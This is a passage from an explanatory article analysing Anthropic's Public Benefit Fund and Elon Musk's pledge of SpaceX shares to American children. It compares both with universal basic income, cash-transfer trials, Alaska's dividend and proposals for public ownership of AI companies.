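| Close on 20 November | $75.3 billion | $1,046 |
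| First trade, 19 November | $94.4 billion | $1,311 |
| Expected $2 trillion listing | $100 billion | $1,389 |

At the 20 November price, the fund could give each child about eight times the value of one SpaceX share in early December. It could instead give each child nearly 12 Anthropic shares.

The fund could not quickly turn its stock into $75 billion of cash. It holds 847 million shares, nearly as many as the 980 million Anthropic sold in the largest IPO ever. That IPO raised $81.3 billion, compared with $75 billion for SpaceX's in June on the same basis, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Selling the fund's shares in a short time would probably push the price down, so the fund would have to sell over several years or give away the shares themselves.

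### How do the two promises differ?

The table compares the fund with the share Musk promised from his own holding. It leaves out the second share, which comes from SpaceX.

| | Public Benefit Fund | Musk's October pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Who bears the cost? | All of Anthropic's shareholders | Musk |
| How large is it? | $75.3 billion on 20 November | Up to $9.5 billion at the early December price |
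| How much of the company? | About 4.7% | About 0.5% |
| Who benefits? | Anthropic has not decided; nonprofits and groups of workers are possible | Children with Trump Accounts |
| Who chooses the recipients? | Anthropic's board, and later four managers | Musk set one rule for everyone |
| How firm is it? | The shares are in the fund, but it need not pay out | A public promise, with no shares delivered yet |
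| When do people benefit? | No date | Shares due in June 2027, though most children must wait years to sell |
| What is it for? | Anthropic's mission, including help with job losses | Musk gave no purpose in his October post |

Comparing the two by size makes Anthropic look slightly too generous. Its leaders committed the company's stock, so Google, Amazon and IPO investors will bear part of the cost, whereas Musk alone will bear the cost of the share he pledged. SpaceX's gift of a second share is more like Anthropic's fund, and at $9.2 billion it is about an eighth of the size.

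The Anthropic co-founders' own pledge is a better comparison for personal generosity. They have said they will give away 80% of their stock, while Musk's October pledge covers 1.5% of his SpaceX shares. But in 2012 Musk also signed the Giving Pledge, a promise by very rich people to give away at least half their wealth. Neither promise is legally binding.

The two gifts also carry different risks at different times. Anthropic has already set its shares aside but controls them until the fund pays them out. Musk still holds his shares and may not deliver them. Once a SpaceX share is in a child's account, however, he cannot take it back, and nobody at SpaceX can redirect it to another cause.

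### Does the fund have to give anything away?

An ordinary private foundation must give away about 5% of its assets each year. Steven Dean, a law professor at Boston University, told Marketplace that Anthropic's LLC would "be not required to do anything at all" and that Anthropic could take the money back if it chose.

He seems to be right on both points. The 5% rule would require a foundation with $75 billion to pay out about $3.8 billion a year, while the fund has no minimum. And since Anthropic owns the whole LLC, its board could presumably move the shares back to the parent company or cancel them. That would be embarrassing after such a public announcement, but the risk of embarrassment protects the shares less than a legal duty would.

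Anthropic says it is using an LLC because an LLC can switch between different kinds of giving. This flexibility is an advantage because an LLC can give money to anyone, while a US charity can generally give money to individuals only for a charitable purpose, such as relieving poverty. A charity would have trouble paying every worker in a shrinking occupation, including those who are comfortably off.

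Anthropic may have had another, unstated reason. US law generally prevents a private foundation from keeping a large stake in a company that the foundation's insiders control, and gives it about five years to sell donated stock above the limit. Anthropic's co-founders control most of the general vote, so a foundation could not have held 5% of the company for long, and the plan for a stake that grows with the share price would not have worked. Musk's foundation avoids this problem if it passes on his SpaceX shares quickly.

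Anthropic also saves no tax when it moves shares to the LLC, because a transfer to its own subsidiary is not a donation. It can claim a deduction only when the fund gives to a charity, so it has some financial reason to pay out. Musk, by contrast, gets his deduction before any child has a share.

Charities cannot support political candidates and can do only limited lobbying, while LLCs can do both. Anthropic promised in October that it would not use the fund's stock for lobbying or political giving in any country. Token Runner notes that the S-1 does not repeat this promise, so for now it rests on a post that Anthropic could revise.

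#### Who will run it?

For now, Anthropic's board decides what the fund gives away. Four managers will take over once the board approves rules for governing the fund, according to 日本時事新聞. Three are co-founders of Anthropic: Jack Clark, chief executive Dario Amodei, and his sister Daniela Amodei, who is president and chairs the board. The fourth is Neil Buddy Shah, who heads the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a charity that works to improve health care in low- and middle-income countries. His appointment may be a sign that some of the money will go abroad, which Musk's pledge rules out.

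Shah also chairs the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. The trust elects four of the company's seven directors and is meant to keep the company true to its public purpose. It would be the natural body to supervise the fund, but its chairman will help run the fund. Mowshowitz (2026) also concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the co-founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

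Brady objected that the LLC lets Dario Amodei and other leaders use the money as they see fit, and that people disagree about what counts as a public good. She slightly overstated the first point, since the board has the final say until the new rules exist. But she was largely right, because a majority of the four managers could approve a grant without agreement from anyone outside the founding group.

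Outsiders have little power to object. Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, where shareholders in a listed public benefit corporation need at least 2% of its stock, or $2 million worth, to sue over how directors balance profit and public purpose. A laid-off worker who thought the fund should have helped would have no case.

Anthropic could meet much of Dean's criticism by setting a minimum yearly payment, appointing independent managers and giving up the right to take the shares back. It said in October that it would publish details of the fund's structure and governance in the coming months. It also plans to report on its public benefit work. Until it publishes the fund's details, the fund is best understood as a reserve of stock that Anthropic intends to give away.

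### Should the shares go directly to the public?

Musk advised Anthropic to give its shares "directly to the public". Sorace, Nitzberg and Kazin (2026) reported the next day, in *Anthropic silent on whether it will distribute shares to Americans*, that the company had not said whether it would. Anthropic's original post had mentioned possible direct distributions, but to "specific populations" rather than everyone.

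Musk did not spell out his argument, but there is a good case for direct gifts. A universal rule prevents favouritism, because nobody has to apply for a grant or persuade a committee, and families who dislike SpaceX get the same share as those who admire it. A $75 billion fund, by contrast, could make many organisations dependent on Anthropic's goodwill. Researchers who hoped for a grant might hesitate to criticise the company, and Anthropic could end up funding some of the groups best placed to judge its effect on workers.

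Direct gifts also get money out of the giver's hands. Anthropic could spend years designing the ideal programme while its fund paid out nothing.

The main argument against universal gifts is that even a very large sum gives each person little. Divided among about 340 million Americans, the fund's $75.3 billion comes to about $220 each. The same money could give $75,000 each to a million people who had lost their jobs. To make the fund last, its managers could spend 4% a year, or about $3 billion, which would give each of those people $3,000 a year.

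Musk's pledge is also a poor match for the problem Anthropic described. AI will put adults out of work before it affects anyone now at primary school. A parent who loses work in 2027 could not use the child's SpaceX share to pay the rent. And a child with rich parents gets as much as a child in foster care.

Targeting is difficult in practice, though. An employer may cut staff because of AI, a weak economy or both, and a worker can rarely prove which. The fund would need a test simple enough to use, such as whether a person worked in a fast-shrinking occupation. It would then pay some people who would have lost their jobs without AI and miss others whom AI displaced.

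Anthropic's fund would probably have more to give when people need it most, because AI capable enough to replace a great many workers would probably also make Anthropic worth more. The growth rule strengthens this effect. After three milestones the fund could hold more than $500 billion, if it had given nothing away. But if another company's AI takes over the work, the jobs could disappear while Anthropic's shares fall, so a fund with stock from several AI companies would be safer.

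Brady thought the fund might not make up for the jobs that AI destroys, even if it held a massive amount of money. That is plausible, because if 5 million workers each lost $50,000 of pay a year, the total would be $250 billion a year, more than three times what the fund held in November.

A targeted fund could do much more good per dollar than one share for every child, but only if it pays out and chooses its recipients well. Anthropic has not yet shown that its fund will do either. Musk's plan is cruder, but people can check far more easily whether he has carried it out.

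### Why did both promises come in October 2026?

#### Anthropic's motives

Anthropic's stated motive was to pursue its mission more flexibly and on a larger scale, and there is some evidence that it means this. The co-founders made their 80% pledge when the company began, and the matching programme was running long before October. In June, Fortune (2026) reported Daniela Amodei's view that philanthropy is part of how the co-founders think the company should operate. She was discussing Claude Corps, a programme in which Anthropic pays people to work at nonprofits and gives at least 400 of those organisations $10,000 each.

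Journalists suggested another motive. Brady thought Anthropic might be trying to win public support before listing its shares. Rao (2026), in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*, also pointed out that the company was preparing for a record IPO while the public was growing more hostile to AI. Marketplace covered the two promises on 20 October and, the same day, reported on a survey in which AI ranked high among Americans' fears.

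The fund appeared eight days before the S-1, which fits that explanation but fits a practical one equally well. Anthropic had to tell investors about the 5% before they bought shares, so the filing would have disclosed it anyway. Approval was also easier to get while the company was private and had fewer shareholders. The timing explains why Anthropic acted before the IPO, but is little evidence of whether it wanted to do good or improve its image, and it may well have wanted both.

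#### Musk's motives

Musk gave no reason for the pledge in October beyond his advice to Anthropic. In November, SpaceX said the pledge was meant to widen ownership for the next generation.

Rivalry between the two AI companies probably explains the timing of the pledge. By promising shares to individual children, Musk made Anthropic's plan look vague and bureaucratic when the company wanted good publicity. SpaceX's IPO was already over, so he had less need than Anthropic to impress new investors.

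Brady pointed to the Treasury's September rule on donated stock and to the tax savings. The rule explains why Musk could make the promise in October but not earlier. The tax savings are less persuasive as a motive, since he would still end up billions of dollars poorer.

#### Pressure from Washington

Both companies also had reason to think about the government. SpaceX had been talking with officials about a stock gift since June. Musk posted his pledge two weeks before the congressional elections on 3 November. A gift to every child through accounts named after the president was welcome news for the administration, but no published evidence shows that the election influenced Musk's timing.

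For AI companies, the larger worry is that Congress might require them to share. Brady noted that some people expect governments to regulate leading AI developers like public utilities. The companies might then have to pay dividends to the public in return for using shared resources such as energy and intellectual property. She doubted that any chief executive would want to put assets into a government fund they could not control, and saw this as a reason for them to give voluntarily first.

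That is a guess about motives, but Anthropic and Musk did each decide how much to give, to whom and on what terms. Under a law, Congress would make those decisions. If voters feel that AI companies are already sharing their wealth, politicians may find it harder to demand more. The gifts could also have the opposite effect, because once a company agrees that the public should own 5% of it, someone is bound to ask why the figure isn't 10%.

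## Is the pledge a form of universal basic income?

Musk's pledge is not a universal basic income (UBI), which pays everyone cash at regular intervals without a means test or work requirement. Nearly every child would benefit and nobody would have to do anything in return, but each would get a single share of stock that most could not spend for years. The pledged shares were worth $10.5 billion in October, enough to fund a UBI of $1,000 a month for every American adult for a little over one day. Musk favours a large regular income for everyone, but he wants the federal government to provide it.

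### How close does it come to the definition?

The Basic Income Earth Network, an association of researchers and campaigners, defines a basic income as a regular cash payment made to every individual, rather than to households, with no means test or work requirement. The philosopher Widerquist, in *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*, gives much the same definition. He adds that people keep the payment however much they earn, though they would probably pay tax on their earnings.

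| Feature of a UBI | October pledge | If Musk gives a share every year |
|---|---|---|
| Universal | Nearly all children, no adults | Nearly all children, no adults |
| Individual | Yes | Yes |
| Unconditional | Yes, but with limits on use | Yes, but with limits on use |
| Regular | No | Yearly, until the child is about to turn 18 |
| Cash | No | No |

The pledge is universal only among children, who make up about 21% of the US population. Within that group, eligibility is broad because parents do not have to work, look for work or prove what they earn.

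The limits apply when the child withdraws the money. Early withdrawals for most purposes carry a tax penalty, whereas a UBI recipient can spend the money on anything.

Musk's Thanksgiving promise of another share every year would make the gift regular, but it would not work like an income. A child could not spend any of the shares before the year they turned 18, and by then the gifts would have stopped. The child would instead enter adulthood with savings, much like those from the British Child Trust Funds.

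Musk seems to have accepted this from the start. *Beware of AI billionaires bearing gifts* (Crosby and Sims, 2026) reports that he replied "Yes" on X to a post about distributing the shares through Trump Accounts.

*马斯克宣布向美国每名儿童赠送一股SpaceX，Anthropic同日设公益基金应对AI就业冲击* (2026), from the Chinese business site Huxiu, instead contrasts the pledge with Social Security, the US public pension system. It points out that Congress created Social Security in 1935, that workers fund it from their wages, and that voters can change it. Musk alone decides whether his gifts continue. A UBI does not strictly require a law, and a private donor could in principle pay one. But families can plan around an income only if they can count on the next payment, and a post on X gives them much less assurance of that than an act of Congress.

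### What would a real UBI cost?

The US has about 342.9 million people, according to Burleigh, and roughly 271 million of them are adults. Paying each adult $1,000 a month would cost $3.25 trillion a year, about 10% of GDP.

| Source of money | Amount | How long it would pay every adult $1,000 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Musk's October pledge | $10.5 billion | 28 hours |
| Musk's and SpaceX's shares together, at the October price | $21 billion | 2.4 days |
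| Anthropic's fund on 20 November | $75.3 billion | 8.5 days |
| Musk's entire fortune in October | $904 billion | About 100 days |

The last row assumes that Musk could sell everything he owns without lowering its price, which he could not. Burleigh similarly calculated that Musk's fortune would come to about $2,636 for each person in the country.

Peter Diamandis, the entrepreneur who founded the XPRIZE competitions, calculated in *You're Going to Own a Piece of AI* (2026) that Musk's gift and Anthropic's fund together equal roughly two days of America's paychecks. Anthropic's fund makes up most of that total. Americans earn about $13 trillion a year in wages and salaries, so Musk's $10.5 billion would equal about seven hours of pay.

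Many supporters of UBI think the gross cost of $3.25 trillion exaggerates the burden. If the government pays a dentist $12,000 a year and raises her taxes by the same amount, the gross cost rises by $12,000, but she is no richer or poorer and nobody else has paid anything. The net cost counts only the money that moves from some people to others.

On that basis, a UBI can be far cheaper. Widerquist and the economist Jack Rossbach estimate that one just large enough to eliminate official poverty would cost 2.67% of GDP, down from more than 9% half a century ago. That is roughly $850 billion a year with a GDP of about $32 trillion, and Musk's gift would cover four and a half days of it.

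### How many shares would make an income?

Musk called his October gift "the first of many". At $146.03 a share, the price reporters used, a child would need nearly seven shares a month, or about 82 a year, to receive $1,000 a month.

| Value per child per year | Shares per child per year | Shares for 72 million children per year | How long Musk's 4.8 billion shares would last |
|---|---|---|---|
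| $146 | 1 | 72 million | 67 years |
| $1,200 ($100 a month) | 8 | 590 million | 8 years |
| $2,200 | 15 | 1.1 billion | 4.4 years |
| $12,000 ($1,000 a month) | 82 | 5.9 billion | 10 months |

The third row matches the federal child tax credit, which is worth up to $2,200 per child in 2026. This is a reasonable threshold for calling a yearly gift an income, since many families rely on the credit to help pay their bills. Musk would have to give each child about 15 shares a year to match it.

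Even that many shares would provide an income only if families could sell them and spend the proceeds. To get $1,000 a month for each child, families would have to sell more than $860 billion of SpaceX stock a year. Sales on that scale would drive the price down, so each child would need even more shares to get the same amount.

### What has Musk said about basic income?

Musk supported UBI for years before he began talking about universal high income. In November 2016 he told CNBC that automation made some form of UBI quite likely, and in February 2017 he told a summit in Dubai that it would be necessary. He repeated the view in August 2021, when Tesla announced its plan for a humanoid robot.

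By November 2023, Musk was predicting a high income rather than a basic one. *Elon Musk says AI will remove need for jobs* (McGlauflin and Abrams, 2023) reported his prediction that AI would end the need to work and create a "universal high income". At the VivaTech conference in Paris in May 2024, he said that in a good outcome probably nobody would have a job. According to Huxiu, he specified that the income would be high rather than basic, and said there would be no shortage of goods or services.

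At that point Musk was describing a result he expected from cheap and plentiful goods. He said much the same at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, where he called AI and robotics "the path to abundance for all". Fortune (2026) noted that he had said little about how a universal income would work.

#### Federal checks

On 17 April 2026 he went from predicting this to proposing it, writing on X that "Universal HIGH INCOME via checks issued by the Federal government" was the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the post had more than 32 million views within hours.

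Commentators doubted that "universal high income" was a new idea. Semafor's *Elon Musk wants to give everyone “universal high income”* called it a "new spin" on UBI, and Widerquist called it "little more than a rebranding". Widerquist's argument holds if "basic" means a base of any size that people can add to by working, but not if it means just enough for basic needs. For decades, he and other UBI supporters have wanted the highest UBI the economy can sustain, without giving it another name.

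Musk also argued that the checks would not cause inflation, because AI and robots would increase the supply of goods by far more than the checks increased the money supply. His reasoning is sound if output grows that fast. But if the government created new money to pay every adult $1,000 a month, the US money supply of about $23 trillion would grow by around 14% in the first year. Output would have to grow at a similar rate to keep prices steady, and the American economy usually grows by 2% or 3% a year.

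Widerquist thinks Musk's prediction is possible but naive. He expects that the government would eventually have to tax wealthier people more to limit their spending, and he criticises Musk for leaving that out. The omission is serious because Musk would be among the first to pay such a tax.

Some things, such as penthouses, would also stay scarce even if robots made everything else cheap. Robots can build more towers, but most people still cannot live on the top floor. According to eWeek's *Elon Musk Proposes ‘Universal High Income’ to Combat Rising AI Unemployment*, X users asked Musk how everyone could afford a penthouse, and he stood by the idea.

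#### Will money matter?

Musk has also wondered whether people will need an income at all. His model is the Culture series of novels by Iain M. Banks, in which superintelligent machines run a society with no shortages and no ordinary jobs. Diamandis asked Musk whether money would lose value just as he became a multi-trillionaire, and Musk replied, "Yeah, pretty much." Fortune (2026) reported the exchange in June, when SpaceX's stock market listing had just pushed Musk's wealth past $1.1 trillion.

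In September Musk told China Media Group, a state broadcaster, that he expected "effectively universal high income" and said "it's not clear to me that money will even matter in the future". He spoke at the White House the same month, and Stanciuc (2026), in *“AI, or SI, pardon me” will give you better healthcare*, reported that he thought an age of abundance was the most likely outcome and that he promised everyone better healthcare than he gets now.

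Three weeks later he promised children stock.

### Does the gift fit what Musk predicts?

The pledge fits badly with Musk's more confident predictions. A baby born in 2026 cannot withdraw anything from a Trump Account until 2044. In November 2025 Musk said that work could become optional within 10 to 20 years, or between 2035 and 2045. If he is right, and money then stops mattering, the share will be useless by about the time the child can withdraw it.

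Some people who work on AI have already drawn this conclusion about their own savings. Huxiu mentions Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who stopped saving for retirement at 28, and Trenton Bricken of Anthropic, who finds it hard to imagine leaving all his money in an account until he is 60. Musk is asking American children to do something similar with one share.

Musk could answer that he is only unsure whether money will matter, since his words were "It's not clear to me." Someone with that doubt might sensibly want children to own something in case money still matters in 2044. Older children also have less time to wait, and many could probably sell the share and spend the money before any age of abundance arrives.

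The gift fits better with Musk's dislike of leaving the money to a committee, since he told Anthropic to give its shares "directly to the public". Monthly government checks would also go directly to people, but in April he wanted Washington to pay for them. Burleigh notes that he has not pledged to finance universal high income himself. In October he offered 1.5% of his SpaceX shares, but he has not connected the offer to his proposal for federal checks.

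### Do commentators see it as a basic income?

Several commentators have discussed the pledge alongside universal basic income (UBI), though few treat them as the same thing. Huxiu discusses the pledge as part of a wider debate about UBI and the social contract. Under the old arrangement, people worked in return for security in old age. Now, it argues, the owners of technology are giving the public stakes on terms the owners set themselves, while Musk keeps 82% of the votes at SpaceX. Diamandis is more enthusiastic and calls the October announcements the first serious attempt to give ordinary Americans a piece of the AI economy. He wants to go further by expanding ownership rather than paying people monthly cash.

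TechRadar's *AI companies don't know how to fix the problems they're creating* rejects the gifts as a solution, calling them "band-aids on an open sore". Crosby and Sims suspect that public relations is at least part of the motive. They cite a September Quinnipiac University poll in which 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. They also quote David Sacks, a friend of Musk's and technology adviser to the president, who had urged every AI company to copy Shotwell's gift because it "would do much to improve the public's image of AI".

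Sacks recommended giving stock because of how it would affect people's view of the industry. That would be an odd argument for a basic income, which people usually defend by its effect on recipients. Someone close to Musk therefore saw the appeal of such gifts in terms of public opinion months earlier, though this doesn't establish what Musk himself was thinking.

### Is AI putting people out of work?

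Companies have so far blamed few layoffs on AI. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026) reports that the bank Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 from May 2023 through October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, compared with the roughly 1.7 million people US employers lay off or dismiss in a typical month. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*. That is only slightly higher than in May 2023.

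The layoff count could be wrong in either direction. A company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, because that sounds better to investors than weak sales. Another may replace workers with software and not mention it. The count also leaves out people companies never hired, which could be the larger effect, since hiring had stalled by November. Goldman does think AI is reducing employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and parts of the technology industry.

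It also estimates that the number of construction jobs connected with data centres is 319,000 above trend. That is more than the number of layoffs blamed on AI, but a graphic designer laid off in Chicago cannot easily retrain as an electrician and move to rural Texas.

Widerquist thinks the damage from automation shows up in low wages, insecure work and rising inequality, not in unemployment. The US has automated a great deal of work over the past half-century, he argues, yet unemployment is no higher than it was in the 1960s, and people who lost good jobs found worse ones. He therefore wants a UBI now rather than after robots have taken every job.

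Musk's gift does little about either version of the problem, because it goes to children and a laid-off worker without children would get nothing.

The same $10.5 billion, divided among the 208,000 workers in Goldman's count, would come to about $50,000 each, or $1,000 a month for more than four years.

### What happens when people get $1,000 a month?

OpenResearch, a nonprofit backed by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, ran the largest American trial of the idea in Texas and Illinois from 2020 to 2023. Researchers chose 1,000 people at random to receive $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions. Another 2,000 received $50 a month and served as the control group.

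According to Pathways to Work, a US government database, participants had to be aged 21 to 40, with a household income of no more than three times the federal poverty level. The organisers excluded anyone who lived in public housing or whose household received federal disability benefits. The money counted as a gift, so recipients owed no income tax on it.

#### Work

On average, recipients worked about 1.3 fewer hours a week than the control group and were 2 percentage points less likely to have a job. Employment rose in both groups as the pandemic eased, but it rose less among recipients. Excluding the payments, their yearly income was about $1,500 lower than it would otherwise have been, so $12,000 from the programme left a typical recipient about $10,500 better off.

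Leisure took up the largest part of the extra time. Workplace Insight's *If you offer people universal basic income, they work less* puts more weight on the choices people gained, including time for education, looking after relatives or finding more meaningful work. Both accounts can be true, because an average of 1.3 hours could come from a few people making large changes while most made none. But the researchers did not find that recipients moved into clearly better jobs, as many supporters of UBI had hoped.

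#### Spending and well-being

Recipients spent about $310 a month more than the control group. The largest amounts went to food, rent and transport, and recipients also gave more help to friends and relatives.

The money significantly reduced recipients' stress, mental distress and food insecurity in the first year, but those effects faded in the second and third, according to Futurism. OpenResearch concluded that cash gave people more control over their lives but could not by itself solve problems such as chronic illness, a lack of childcare or expensive housing.

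The trial is strong evidence about what a temporary payment does for poorer young adults, but weaker evidence about a permanent UBI. Someone who knows the money will stop after three years has good reason to keep a job, so a lifelong payment might reduce work by more. A small trial also cannot show what would happen to prices, wages and taxes if every adult got the money.

A newer German trial, with results published in 2025, found no fall in work. It gave 122 people who lived alone €1,200 a month for three years. Recipients kept working about 40 hours a week, much like the comparison group, and saved a large part of the money. With so few recipients, though, the trial could easily have missed an effect as small as the American one.

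#### Children

Musk's gift goes to children, but the OpenResearch trial has produced little evidence about them so far. University of Chicago Urban Labs cautions that the early findings do not cover benefits for other household members, including children.

Baby's First Years, another American trial, gave 1,000 low-income mothers in four metropolitan areas either $333 or $20 a month, starting soon after their babies were born. In 2025 the researchers reported that at age four, the children whose mothers got the larger payment did no better than the other children on the main tests of language, self-control, behaviour and brain activity. The pandemic may have hidden some benefit, because the government sent both groups extra money for part of that time.

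The larger payment was $4,000 a year, about 27 times the October price of a SpaceX share, and the mothers could spend it as soon as it arrived.

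## Would shared ownership of AI companies work better than cash?

If AI moves a large part of national income from wages to profits, owning shares could protect people better than cash payments, which a government can cut. But each person would need far more than one share, spread across many companies. Musk's pledge would give America's children a combined stake of about 0.5% in a single company. An adult who has just lost a job would be better off with cash.

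### Why give people shares?

Supporters of universal basic capital want everyone to own a stake in productive assets, so that income comes from ownership as well as from wages or benefits. Berggruen and Gardels, in *Universal Basic Capital*, ask how a country can share its prosperity if paying people for their work no longer does the job. The argument has four steps:

1. AI takes over more of the work that employers now pay people to do.
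2. Wages therefore make up less of national income, and profits make up more.
3. Profits go to the owners of companies. In the US, the top 10% own 93% of all stocks, according to Noema's *Address ‘Affordability’ By Spreading AI Wealth Around*.
4. Everyone else needs a claim on profits, or they will fall behind even while the economy grows.

A government could accept all four steps and still prefer to tax profits and send people cash. In *Controlling the capital after AGI*, Trammell and Ho (2026), of the research group Epoch AI, explain why some people want the public to own shares. Workers may have won the vote and the welfare state partly because they could strike. If machines do all the work, people lose that power, and a future government might stop paying them. A shareholder keeps a legal claim on a company's dividends even if the company moves abroad.

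Trammell and Ho think this worry may be too fatalistic, since rich countries already support many elderly and disabled people whose labour has little market value. That is only partly reassuring. Today's workers pay for pensions because they expect to receive them later, and that bargain could weaken if few people worked.

People could use a cash income to buy shares. Trammell and Ho suggest the state might still provide shares because many people would save too little, or because a few very rich owners could become dangerously powerful.

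### Will there be enough profit to share?

Shares are a good substitute for wages only if AI profits are very large. *An AI Capability Threshold for Rent-Funded Universal Basic Income* (Nayebi, 2025) estimates that AI would have to be five or six times as productive as existing automation for its profits to fund a basic income costing 11% of GDP. In the US, that income would cost about $3.5 trillion a year, slightly more than paying every adult $1,000 a month. If the public owned half the shares in AI companies, the companies would need annual profits of $7 trillion, more than a fifth of GDP, to pay for it.

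OpenAI, one of the leading AI companies, was "certainly losing money", according to Sebastian Mallaby in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*.

The profits also have to last. If several companies sell equally good AI, competition will push prices down towards costs, and customers will get most of the benefit. Share prices can fall long before anyone knows which companies will win. International Business Times' *AI Stocks Lose $6 Trillion. Pension Funds Face Hidden Exposure Risks* (2026) reported on one such fall in November.

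Finally, shared ownership works only if the profits from AI go to the companies whose shares people own. They might instead go to chipmakers, landowners or ordinary businesses that use AI to cut their costs. A child whose only investment is a SpaceX share would get none of Anthropic's profits if Anthropic won most of the market. A broad index fund reduces this risk, though it misses companies that stay private.

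### The American Equity Fund

OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2021), proposed a fund that would give every citizen over 18 a yearly payment of cash and shares. Large companies would pay an annual tax of 2.5% of their market value in shares, which they could issue to cover the tax. Owners of private land would pay a tax of 2.5% of its value in dollars.

Altman projected about $13,500 per adult after ten years. His assumptions lead to nearly that figure:

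- US companies were worth $50 trillion and private land $30 trillion. He assumed that both would double, to a total of $160 trillion.
- The tax itself would reduce those values by 15%, to $136 trillion.
- A 2.5% tax on that would raise $3.4 trillion, or $13,600 for each of 250 million adults.

About $5,100 of this would come from land, so the plan does not depend entirely on company profits. The calculation includes every US company, but the tax would apply only to those above a certain size, so the real payment would be somewhat smaller.

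Altman preferred a tax paid in shares because companies can hide profits, delay them or move them abroad. He also wanted citizens to gain when companies did well. If a company issued new shares every year to pay the tax, the original investors would own half of the company after about 27 years.

People could sell the shares they received, but could not sell or borrow against future payments. Altman also suggested a constitutional amendment to limit the tax rate, so that voters could not keep raising it to give themselves more.

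### Public wealth funds

In a public wealth fund, the government owns the investments on everyone's behalf. OpenAI proposed one in the policy paper behind *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) and described the paper's ideas as "intentionally early and exploratory". AI companies would provide part of the starting money, according to Fortune (2026). The fund would buy a range of assets across the AI economy and pay the returns directly to citizens.

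By July, OpenAI was in very preliminary talks about giving the government 5% of the company, perhaps through Trump Accounts, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). OpenAI hoped other AI companies would give similar stakes, but Tom's Hardware reported that Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated they would. Anthropic had separately supported "universal pre-distributive capital accounts", with priority for people whose jobs AI threatens.

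Altman's 5% is much less than he proposed in 2021 with the American Equity Fund. Under that plan, OpenAI would have handed over about 5% in the first two years at the full rate, and more after that.

Senator Bernie Sanders's bill of 18 June 2026 would impose a one-time 50% tax, payable in stock, on the largest AI companies. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* summary sets the threshold at $200 million in yearly AI sales. Companies with other businesses would have to separate them from their AI business within 90 days, so SpaceX would probably have to split its AI business from its rockets and give the public half of the AI business.

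*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, says that paying out 5% of the fund each year could give every American more than $1,000. The arithmetic is correct, since $350 billion split among 343 million people is $1,020 each. But companies that lose money rarely pay dividends, so the fund might have to sell stock to pay people. If it sold 5% of its shares every year, it would have half of them left after about 13 years.

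Sanders's office also says the companies, not the government, would bear any losses. That is misleading, because the public's shares would fall along with everyone else's. A 30% drop would reduce a $1,000 payment to $700.

President Trump first suggested an American sovereign wealth fund in February 2025, but Schena found in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (2026) that his administration had made little progress. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) reported in June that Trump was discussing voluntary stakes in AI companies. Voters may want more than that, since Schena cites a June survey in which about seven in ten Americans said AI companies should have to transfer half their stock to a public fund.

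### The Windfall Clause

*The Windfall Clause* (2019) proposes that AI companies promise in advance to donate a significant part of any extremely large profits, defined as profits a company could earn only through a breakthrough that transformed the economy. The donations would benefit humanity broadly, so the money could go to more than one country.

The clause's main attraction is its timing. A company that thinks such profits are unlikely gives up little by signing now, but its shareholders would probably fight the same promise once the company had made the profits. *Democratising AI* (2023) describes the clause as a middle way, given the concern that taxes might not capture enough of a dominant company's profits.

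However, the clause would not cover ordinary profits. If 50 companies each made a moderate profit from replacing workers, none might reach the threshold. Shareholders, by contrast, have a claim on profits of any size. Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund is a partial version of shared ownership, since it can grow with the company's share price.

### What has Alaska's dividend done?

Alaska has run a public wealth fund, the Alaska Permanent Fund, since 1976. The state invests some of its oil revenue in the fund, which now holds $91 billion. It has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982, and adults and children get the same amount. The Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division's *2026 PFD Amount* (2026) lists this year's payment as $1,200, including $200 of energy relief.

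Alaska's Permanent Fund holds roughly $133,000 for each person who gets a dividend, so this year's payment is about 0.9% of its value. Much of the rest of its earnings goes to public services. The fund pays for 50% to 60% of state operations in an ordinary year, according to Brooks (2025) in *Alaska’s 2025 Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000*.

To match the dividend, a national fund would have to pay everyone in the US $1,200 a year, or about $410 billion in total. At Sanders's 5% payout, that would take a fund of $8.2 trillion. If the fund also supported public services and paid out only 0.9% of its value in dividends, it would need about $45 trillion.

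#### Do Alaskans work less?

*The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (Jones and Marinescu, 2022) found no effect from Alaska's dividend on the proportion of Alaskans with a job. Because nearly everyone in the state gets the dividend, the study compared Alaska with a combination of other states, including Utah, Wyoming and Washington, weighted to resemble Alaska before the payments began. From 1982 to 2014, Alaska's employment rate was only 0.1 percentage points higher than that of the combined states.

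Part-time work did rise by 1.8 percentage points, or 17%, mainly among married women. Some may have cut their hours, while others may have taken a part-time job when they otherwise wouldn't have worked.

Jones and Marinescu think the dividend's two effects on employment may cancel out. Earlier research on lottery winners suggests that receiving the money would, by itself, reduce employment by 1.7 percentage points. But people spend the money locally, which creates jobs, and studies of similar spending suggest a gain of about 1 point.

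The "no effect" result is imprecise. The data are consistent with anything from a 3-percentage-point fall in employment to a 3.3-point rise, a range that includes the 2-point fall in OpenResearch's trial of $1,000 a month. A 2018 study by Feinberg and Kuehn, which Jones and Marinescu discuss, found that the dividend reduced working hours, though its method leaves out the effect of local spending.

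Alaska's experience is good evidence that a small, permanent payment does not cause large numbers of people to stop working. It is not evidence about the effects of a payment big enough to live on. It is also weak evidence about giving people shares, because Alaskans receive cash and cannot sell their part of the fund.

### Where does Musk's pledge fit?

| Plan | Voluntary? | What it draws on | Who holds the assets? | Can people sell? |
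|---|---|---|---|---|
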